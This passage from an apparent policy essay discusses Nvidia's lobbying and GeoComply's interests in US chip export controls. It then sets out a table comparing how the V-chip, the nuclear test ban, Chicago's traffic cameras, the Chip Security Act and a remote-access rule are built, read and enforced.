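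Critics reply that export controls are meant to reduce sales, so lost sales are no reason to abandon them. They also distrust Nvidia's influence. In 2025 the company led a successful lobbying effort against a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. Eastland reported that Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, told Huang at a hearing in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million on the campaign. Huang now says the best chips should go to American companies, and Nvidia says it trusts Congress and the administration to decide which chips China may buy. The company also supports a law to give the remote-access rule a firm legal basis.

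Other possible tool builders want more tracking. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* praises the Chip Security Act and predicts that location checks will become the main way to comply with it. GeoComply sells location-checking technology, so it could profit if that happens. Legislators who heard only from Nvidia or only from GeoComply would get a one-sided view of what tracking can do and what it costs.

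If Foster's account is accurate, Nvidia's engineers were more useful to Congress than the company's industry group was. Strict separation would have deprived Congress of the engineers' advice. But the advice would have been more useful if they had given it on the record, where GeoComply and independent experts could have challenged it.

### The cases side by side

The table lists the two American chip measures separately because they have different authors and rely on different kinds of evidence.

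| | Who set the rule | Who built the tool | Who reads its output | Who judges a breach | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-chip | Congress and the FCC for the device; parents for the limit | Television manufacturers | The television, using broadcasters' ratings | An industry board, for complaints about ratings | Missing labels; few parents set a limit |
| Nuclear test ban | States, by treaty | States and an international commission, with scientists' designs | The data centre, then each state | States | Treaty not in force; very small tests hard to detect |
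| Chicago's cameras | Illinois and Chicago | Redflex, then Xerox | Company staff, then reviewers for the city | City hearing officers, then courts | Bribery; an unannounced change to the yellow-light setting |
| Chip Security Act (not yet law on 4 December 2026) | Congress for the aim; Commerce Department for the mechanism | Nvidia and possibly others | Depends on the mechanism; with Fleet Intelligence, customers and Nvidia | Commerce Department, then courts | Too early to say; the seller may run the tool that checks its customers |
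| Remote-access rule | Treasury and National Security Council, through the Commerce Department | Nobody; sellers rely on customer records | Chip sellers and data centres | Commerce Department, then courts | Undefined terms; doubtful legal authority |
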